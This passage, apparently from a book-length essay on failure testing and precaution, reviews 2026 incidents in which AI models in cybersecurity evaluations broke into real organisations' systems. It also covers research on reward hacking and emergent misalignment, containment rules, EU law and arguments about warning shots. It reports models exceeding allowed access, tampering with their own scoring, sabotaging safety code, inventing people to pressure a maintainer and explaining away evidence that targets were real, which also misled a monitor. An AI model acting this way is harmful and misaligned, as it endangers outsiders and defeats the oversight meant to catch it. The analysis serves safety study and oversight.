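I think this is good evidence for testing for more than the failures one predicts. Someone who calculated the value of information beforehand would have put the chance of this outcome near zero, so a test for it would have looked like a waste of money. But the experts were asked about surprise, not probabilities, and the team ran the survey because they already had a surprising result. Nobody surveys experts about all the experiments that turn out as expected, so we can't tell from this survey how often such tests find something unexpected. The test was also very safe, because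 the AI model only answered questions. A tester could have found the effect without foreseeing it by asking every AI model a broad set of questions after extra training.

Later experiments made the effect easier to produce. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained AI models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time, even though some of the models were very small. That same month, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the effect. When *Nature* published the work by Betley and colleagues in January 2026, the rate had reached about 50% in a newer model, GPT-4.1.

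### Cheating in ordinary training

All those experiments used deliberately chosen bad examples, but a developer's normal training may also accidentally teach bad behaviour. If the program that scores practice tasks in reinforcement learning has a flaw, the AI model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that an AI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating on the programming tasks was acceptable largely prevented it from learning other bad behaviour as well.

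In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. To see what such flaws could do, its researchers then trained a large AI model on 80 real tasks that other AI models had cheated on, or could have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the trained model was strongly driven to score well. In simulations it attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training.

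OpenAI reported that in July 2026 several of its AI models gained internet access during security evaluations and entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic tested AI models in a simplified simulation of that attack. A model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%), while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

The comparison is persuasive evidence of the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence of its size in normal training, because the researchers used a concentrated dose of flawed tasks, whereas a normal training run mixes them with many sound ones. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its clean-up in the spring was worthwhile. A bigger problem is that one of the eight AI models that scored zero, Claude Mythos 5, had by then attacked real organisations in two other sets of tests.

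### Exercises that were supposed to be offline

These attacks happened in "capture the flag" exercises, which people also use to train human security experts. The testers hide a piece of data in a simulated computer network and tell the AI model to break in and find it.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, across three separate incidents, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems.

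| Claude AI model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful code that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

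An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. According to their instructions, the AI models were in a simulation without internet access. They actually had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The testers had relied on one claim, that the exercise was sealed. If that had been true, an AI model could not have hurt anyone outside, however aggressively it acted, so nearly all the risk lay in the chance that the claim was false. This is an everyday case of Ord and colleagues' flawed-argument formula. Studying the AI models more carefully would have left the risk about the same, while an hour spent trying to reach the internet from inside the exercise might have removed most of it.

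According to Anthropic, that check was missing, as were live monitoring and a more thorough reading of the records afterwards. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. None of the affected organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks.

The instructions falsely said that the AI model had no internet access, which probably made matters worse. Without access, any company the model found would have to be part of the exercise, so the testers had given it a reason to ignore signs that a target was real. A fictional company also shared its name with a real one, which added to the confusion. A quick search for the name might have prevented the overlap.

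### A risk judgement that nobody had revisited

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, had deliberately left internet access on because it wanted to know what a capable human attacker could do with the models, and such an attacker would be online. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's security tests at the time.

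AISI's *Incident Report* covers one exercise, which testers ran 122 times with seven AI models in July 2026. AI models acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise 19 times, across 10 of the runs.

| AI model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

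AISI decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk when AI models were weaker, and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as they improved. Unlike the operators at Chernobyl, AISI's testers could follow the same procedure as before, but the old risk estimate no longer applied to the newer models. One remedy would be for every such judgement to expire when a more capable model arrives, so that somebody has to make it again.

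The testers had not told the AI models to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if no permitted solution existed. That may have encouraged the AI models to look elsewhere, but it can't be the full explanation, because in other runs an AI model had what it needed and still went outside the exercise.

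Nobody was watching the runs live for this kind of behaviour. The first unsanctioned actions took place on 25 July. On 28 July a general security alarm picked up unusual network traffic, and staff stopped everything within an hour. Until then, outsiders had done most to limit the damage, including the maintainer and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. The reactor teams in Idaho had cleared everyone from the area before they began, but the people within reach of this test did not know about it.

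### Why the two rates are not comparable

Anthropic's and AISI's figures measure different things. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, and AISI's ten in 122 is about 8%, nearly two thousand times Anthropic's rate. Another 1,000 runs would include about 80 bad ones at AISI's rate and probably none at Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | All runs it identified in which Claude could have obtained internet access, from many evaluations | Every run of one exercise |
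| Internet access | Open by mistake where the incidents happened | Allowed in every run |
| What the AI model was told | It had no internet access | Nothing against using the internet to act on outsiders |
| What counted as a bad run | Entering a real organisation's systems | Any action outside the exercise, including failed ones |

Anthropic's standard might exclude AISI's worst run, because the attack on the software project failed. Anthropic's own count might be higher if it used AISI's standard.

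The denominators are also partly a matter of choice. AISI began with an exercise in which something had already gone wrong, and this pushes the rate up. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. If those transcripts contained no further cases, AISI could just as truthfully report ten bad runs in about 40,000, or 0.025%.

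Anthropic has similarly revised its own figures. In September it added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from exercises with internet access, which staff noticed only while gathering material for an outside review. They then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but this rate is even less useful because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with breaking into computers.

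Even the figure of 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 is less reliable than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One AI agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. One bad run may therefore have made later ones more likely.

### What the AI models wrote about their targets

These AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. In July Anthropic relied heavily on this reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated, so the company concluded that its models had been misled and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The company was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

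In its September analysis, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. It now blames two faults in the AI models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a reckless willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The first explanation was plausible, like the lithium explanation for Castle Bravo, but it lasted only six weeks.

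Investigators could make corrections quickly because they can restart an AI model from any point in a run, change one thing and see what it does next, which is impossible with a reactor. When researchers restarted the internal research model, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. As they added evidence that its target was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was conclusive.

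Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did the same for AISI's incident. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code and edited the notes it kept on its progress, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Another program imitated the internet, so nothing the AI model did could reach anyone.

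After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. After all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A plain prohibition therefore worked far better than any amount of evidence, but a tester who depended on it alone would still have had trouble about one time in eight. (Testers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might carry more weight.)

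Six of the seven AI models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. For some of the models, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with certain wordings of the question. Asking an AI model whether an action would be wrong is therefore a weak test of whether it will take that action.

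The written reasoning can also mislead other software. Anthropic has a program that checks records of its AI models' past work for dangerous behaviour. When it was given the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the AI model's claim that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. This casts some doubt on the search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude read the suspicious ones, although that search did find all four known incidents again.

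### Realism against containment

Testers at AISI had a reason to allow internet access. If an offline test understates what an AI model can do, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, which would harm many more people than a test could. Developers also have to choose the containment before they know how capable the model is, because the test is how they find out.

But internet access can be restricted without being cut off entirely. AISI says it gave the AI models access so that they could download tools. For that, they only needed a connection that let files in, without the ability to publish code or write to strangers. AISI already used finer controls in its other evaluations, and now requires testers to justify internet access each time.

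Simulating the internet protects outsiders completely, but AI models are getting better at noticing the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their restart experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative. In Anthropic's simulated copy of a misconfigured exercise, the AI models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that something in their surroundings was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against dismissing such results, and the incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated while it was attacking them.

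It is also unclear whether anyone needed the open internet to discover the problem. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of realism with signs of simulation. When it later simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably inflated, because the program running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a contained test could probably have revealed the behaviour before release if anyone had thought of it. This combination moved from the residual state to the list in July 2026.

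### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused security evaluations of unreleased AI models by outside partners, and briefly its own. It now asks partners who test such AI models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules, which Anthropic also applies internally:

- Exercises run without internet access by default, and testers confirm this before every evaluation.
- The AI model first tries to break out of the test environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed one.
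- Testers check that the exercise has a permitted solution.
- The instructions state what is off limits, as an order ("you should not access the internet") and not as a description ("you do not have internet access").
- A monitor watches each run live and ends it if the AI model goes out of bounds.

Letting the AI model try to break out is a deliberate failure test of the containment. It directly tests the assumption that failed, and it has few downsides compared with entering a stranger's database. The wording rule has even fewer, and it helps because an order still applies if somebody has left a connection open and the description turns out to be false, as it did here.

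The evidence for live monitoring is weaker. Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the known incidents, but it designed them in response to those incidents. As with the SPERT-I forecasts, success on known behaviour does not guarantee success on unexpected behaviour.

AISI paused its riskiest security tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its exercises, and that most testing could resume. AISI (2026) later set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the AI model behaves as expected. This is much stricter than its earlier practice, which relied on AI models to stay within the exercise. Argonne's engineers had met the same standard at BORAX-I by using half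 a mile of desert as a buffer.

### Outside reviews

So far, most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the AISI incident on the same day in October, and both found that Mythos 5 had explained away the evidence. Their agreement gives some support for this finding, but less than if they had worked independently, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings during the work.

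METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, is usually chosen to give a third opinion. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the OpenAI case and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) in August. METR also had to check its own evaluations, and reported that a first scan had found no evidence of AI agents attacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

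Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts too. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published either review.

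## Precaution in AI policy and the case for early failures

Testers have to choose their containment before they know what an AI model can do, and the governments and companies that write the rules have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on early, weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

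The landowner with the marsh could reasonably wait if a study would settle the question within a year. There is no such guarantee for AI, because a new model may arrive before anyone has finished studying the last one. Deliberate failure tests can provide evidence sooner, but someone must still decide what to do in the meantime.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's safety framework defines levels of danger for AI models and the protections required at each level. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called the ASL-3 Standard, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic had ruled out that its previous model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. It said its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". Starting early also gave its staff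 time to improve the protections before they were certain to be needed.

This precaution was a fairly light burden. The company added filters for a narrow range of dangerous questions and made the model harder to steal, but still released it.

Later evidence suggests that the danger was small at the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about people with more training. The paper also appeared nine months after Anthropic had to decide.

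By late 2026 Anthropic was applying two thresholds, a lower one for known types of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. If Mowshowitz is right, a policy of adding safeguards in case of doubt could fail, because it works only if the tests give the company a reason to doubt.

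### How improbable a disaster has to be

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had predicted this and argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while NASA's engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100.

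Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of an AI disaster that could kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a risk at that limit still means 800 expected deaths. NASA's target for a crew of seven allowed 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. Meeting the same target with AI would require a risk below about 1 in 100 trillion, and no safety argument is reliable enough to establish a risk that low.

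The rule is more convincing as a guide to which dangers to examine than to what to do about them. Price uses it against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, and argues that dismissing such a danger requires a much higher standard of proof than examining it. That seems right when leading researchers in the field are among the worried. But the same low standard applies to examining disasters that might follow from not building AI, such as a pandemic that better AI could have stopped, so the rule cannot be used to decide which course is safer.

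Some researchers want developers to calculate the danger, as the Los Alamos physicists did before the first nuclear test. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a vastly capable AI system. Tegmark's group had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four kinds of game. When the stronger model had a large advantage, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in the most favourable game and less than 15% of the time in the others. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90%.

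Tegmark's figure has less support than the calculation it is named after. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared two physical rates and never produced a probability, whereas Tegmark's figure is an extrapolation from games to a system that does not exist. Doubt about the method should therefore lower the figure. If the method has an even chance of being wrong, and the probability would then be 10%, the overall probability is 50%. That is still five million times Price's upper limit, so on these numbers the choice of method hardly affects whether people should take the risk seriously.

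### Making developers prove safety

Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, go further than company frameworks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

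In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason (2026) objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that this wording covers existing systems.

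If so, the ban could make the condition for lifting it harder to meet. Scientists are unlikely to agree that superintelligence is safe until they have experimented on weaker systems, which are the ones with precursor traits. A ban could make an exception for tests, as European drug law does, but the tests would still need to be regulated, and how to do so is now in dispute in Brussels.

### Does European law cover a hazardous test?

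The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Under Recital 25, the Act should also respect freedom of science and should not apply to product research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. Three provisions matter for the AI models that attacked outsiders during security evaluations in 2026.

| Provision | What it leaves out of the Act | Doubtful point |
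|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | AI developed and put into service only for scientific research | Whether a security test of a future product is science |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before AI is sold or put into service | Whether AI that a company's own staff already use is in service |
| Definition of a general-purpose model | Models used for research, development or prototypes before they reach the market | Whether the developer's duties can begin earlier |

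The definition gives developers their best argument. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls the definition a structural gap because the duties to test and secure a model apply only once it reaches the market, and the models that escaped were still in internal testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers made a similar point in October.

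On the other side, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the Act applies as soon as a company deploys an AI system, even if only its own staff use it. Article 2(8) would then exempt only the work done before deployment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model falls outside the Act. OpenAI's report on its incident found that a research model for internal use had the broadest confirmed role.

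Article 2(8) adds that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could reply that it meant to test inside a simulation and that the model left the simulation without permission. Accepting that defence would be odd, because it would give a company with an insecure test environment more freedom than one that had openly asked to test on the internet.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses the EU's law on chemicals to work out what counts as "scientific research". That law describes it as work done under controlled conditions and on a small scale. Models deliberately trained to misbehave, such as the sleeper agents, would probably qualify as scientific research, because they exist to demonstrate a failure rather than to improve a product. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous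 scale and a discovery made for its own sake may end up in a product. If the research exemption depended on controlled conditions, a test with an open internet connection would be much less likely to qualify than a sealed one. That would be a sensible distinction for a regulator who wants companies to look for failures.

Researchers outside the big companies may also be subject to the AI Act without realizing it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary practices, such as publishing one's work, can bring a project under the Act.

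The European Commission has not yet taken a public position on OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. Its AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to developers covered, among other things, whether AI models run in environments they cannot break out of.

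As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. The fine for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

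### What precaution costs

Pausing AI development also delays whatever good AI would do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths through better medicine, a one-year pause would lead to 600,000 more deaths. The pause would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than about 1 in 13,000.

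By this calculation, anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent should accept a pause that reduces it even slightly. A year's pause in which nobody learns anything about safety would lead to 600,000 deaths without reducing the risk.

Rivals who do not wait are a stronger objection. Suppose a careful developer would cause a disaster with probability 5%, and a less careful rival with probability 10%. If the careful developer stops, there is a chance c that the rival agrees to stop too, which would lower the risk to 2%. Otherwise the rival gets there first. Stopping is safer only if

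0.02c + 0.10(1 − c) < 0.05

which means that c has to be above about 63%. A developer who doubts that others would follow can therefore favour caution in general and still refuse to pause alone.

Every developer can think of itself as the careful one. If two companies each have a 10% risk and each believes that its own is 5%, both will use this argument to carry on. The argument also supports binding agreements, which raise c, and it does not justify skipping precautions that take almost no time, such as checking whether a test environment has an internet connection.

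### The climb argument

The objections so far rest on the assumption that safety measures make people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this assumption in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who knew this should refuse to give her the chalk.

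Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. *Certain failure.* At some point a safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we add safety measures than if we do not.
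4. *Common decency.* We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not add safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They do not apply the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or to maintenance checklists for aircraft, because these precautions do not lead anyone to build more dangerous instruments or aircraft.

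A simple model shows how the argument works and where it stops working. Suppose AI fails with probability f each year, and that a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage. For every year without a failure, the potential damage grows by a factor g. After each such year there is also a chance e that the danger ends for good, either because people have learned to make AI safe or because they have stopped building the dangerous kind. The expected damage from the first failure is

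f / (1 − g(1 − f)(1 − e))

as long as g(1 − f)(1 − e) is below 1. The table uses g = 1.2, so the potential damage grows by 20% a year. The safety measure halves the yearly chance of failure.

| Yearly chance that the danger ends | Expected damage without the safety measure (f = 50%) | Expected damage with it (f = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 17% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
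| 30% | 0.86 | 0.68 |

In the top row, failure is certain, and halving its yearly probability doubles the expected damage, as expected from the climb argument. In the bottom row, the same measure reduces the expected damage by about a fifth. The effect reverses when e equals 1 − 1/g, which is about 17% here and would be 50% if the potential damage doubled every year. Delaying failure therefore reduces the expected damage if people are likely to use the time to end the danger, but increases it if AI only becomes more dangerous in the meantime.

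### Whether failure is certain

Most people would reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that ordinary optimism is not enough, because when failures are rarer, the first one also comes later and is larger. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will.

Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Each step toward perfect safety is also harder because it takes more precision, whereas doing damage takes none. If people use AI to protect themselves from AI, the two sides may be evenly matched on average, but one bad fluctuation is enough to cause a disaster, and the later the disaster comes, the worse it will be.

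These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard can work forever, but they do not show that it has to. Just as a climber can come down, people can decide to stop building the most dangerous systems, and the chance e in the model includes that decision. Cappelen and colleagues leave that possibility for later research. Their argument is therefore much stronger against safety measures that make it easier to continue than against a ban or a pause, which would keep AI less powerful and so also make the third premise false.

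The second premise fails if people can limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this will not prevent a final catastrophe, because damage is harder to repair than to cause and nobody can bring back the dead. But they do not object to ordinary protections such as antiviral drugs. In their climbing analogy, they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them while falling. Containment has the same effect as the handles if it limits the damage from a fall at any height. Damage also cannot keep growing beyond extinction unless some fates are worse, which they think may be the case.

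### One failure or several

A deeper problem with the second premise is that the climber falls only once, whereas AI may fail many times. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but obviously we should still save it.

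They answer that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. This reply is fair, but it changes what the argument depends on. Let w be the chance that the village's destruction leads people to prevent both later attacks, saving 430,000 lives. If saving the village teaches people nothing, letting the attack on it happen has the higher expected value when w exceeds 2,000/430,000, or about 1 in 215.

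That is a disturbingly low threshold. But it is correct only if prevention has no later benefit, and the people who saved the village may have learned how to save the town. If v is the chance that they did, saving the village is better unless w exceeds v by more than 0.47 percentage points. Like the grid operator comparing q with s, we have to compare two unknown probabilities, the chance that a disaster teaches people enough and the chance that preventing it does.

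Cappelen and colleagues cannot easily argue that people learn more from disasters. They answer the suggestion that a serious first failure would help prevent later ones by saying that institutions may apply its lessons too slowly to keep pace with AI. The same slowness would lower w.

### Withholding the chalk, studying the fall, arranging the fall

Even if early failures are useful, how they come about matters a great deal. Tolerating a failure means leaving out a safety measure in the hope that something goes wrong early. Learning from an accidental failure means trying to prevent it and investigating it thoroughly if it happens anyway. Causing a failure on purpose means choosing the time, the place and the limits on the damage.

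The climb argument is meant to support only the policy of toleration, but it also supports causing failures deliberately. If the climber is certain to fall and every foot she climbs makes the fall worse, the best thing to do is to pull her off the rock at once. Cappelen and colleagues do not recommend this, and most people would recoil from it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, explains part of what is wrong with it. If regulators keep safety rules weak because they want an accident to frighten the public, they use its victims as a mere means to protect other people. Regulators who keep the rules weak to promote economic growth do not use anyone in this way, at least according to philosophers who give moral weight to intentions. But regulators who respect this moral limit cannot aim for an accident that is bad enough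 to bring about a ban and mild enough to survive, so they are relying on luck to get one.

Learning from accidents raises no such objection, but it depends on someone reporting them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required OpenAI to report its July incident but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident and disclosed it publicly.

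A contained test can show where an AI model fails without anyone being hurt. It can go wrong if the containment does not work as the testers expect, as the 2026 incidents showed. Supporters of the climb argument can also object that developers will find a small fault, fix it and continue, so the first large failure comes later and from a stronger AI model. This objection seems correct whenever the only response to a bad result is a patch. It does not apply if a sufficiently bad result would make the developer stop, which is more likely if the developer has set the stopping point in advance.

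### Do warning shots change behaviour?

People who expect an AI disaster sometimes hope for a "warning shot", a failure small enough to survive and frightening enough to change policy. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives several reasons not to count on one.

Warnings about AI tend to be ambiguous. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests. The response was mostly indifference, because the behavior was rare and the situations were contrived, and the next attempt will already seem familiar.

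A clear disaster might also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that people could survive, so any warning would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

Their main historical example is COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the possibility alone might have been expected to persuade governments to stop the riskiest experiments. Yet in August 2025 the page could still describe that research as largely unrestricted worldwide. In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for the most dangerous part of it, so the description is now somewhat dated. But a partial ban in one country, more than six years after the outbreak, is not an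 encouraging precedent for regulating a technology that changes every few months.

Other cases are more hopeful. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced its probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every component, whereas AI developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until it becomes rare. Rerunning the 2026 incidents produced a more detailed diagnosis than their account allows for, although Anthropic's first explanation did not last.

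Among the accidents in earlier sections, those with victims usually led to changes. The fallout from Castle Bravo contributed to a treaty, though only after nine years, and the TGN1412 trial led to new rules for drug trials. The warnings before Columbia and Chernobyl had no victims, and operations continued. These cases may exaggerate how often people ignore near misses, because investigators look for ignored warnings only after a disaster.

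The 2026 evaluation incidents are an exception, since they did little known harm and testers still changed their procedures within about three months. But the changes so far mostly concern how companies and AISI run tests, and no government has stopped the development of more powerful AI models because of the incidents.

A shock also tends to help whoever already has a plan. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reason to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a warning shot to lead to a ban on superintelligence have to prepare in advance.

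### Survival stories and dangers that give no warning

Vredenburgh was responding to a later paper by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, which starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it. They describe four "survival stories", in which AI never becomes powerful enough, people ban it, it leaves people alone because of its goals, or people can always detect and disable a dangerous system. They think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban.

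Vredenburgh agrees, partly because the precautionary principle includes no rule for how many decisions to judge at once. It is likely to permit each release of a slightly better AI model, even if it would forbid the whole series. Stefánsson found the same difficulty with series of small risks, and it is especially awkward for AI because companies release new models so often.

But Vredenburgh doubts that accidents will warn us of every danger. Some risks build up gradually as AI spreads through the economy, the military and government, and connects them in ways that make them fragile. Similarly, banks ran down their cash reserves for years before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to alarm regulators until the whole system was close to collapse. The chance w that a small disaster prevents a large one does not reduce risks of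 this kind, because no small disaster happens first.

After that crisis, central banks began running stress tests. They calculate how a shock, such as a sharp economic downturn, would affect a bank's loans and investments, and check whether the bank would still have enough capital. Vredenburgh wants similar methods for measuring how vulnerable society is to AI, and notes that much of the work remains. Because such tests would simulate failures, they would put nobody at risk. Like the grid planners' simulation in 1996, however, they could reveal only the weaknesses included in their models.
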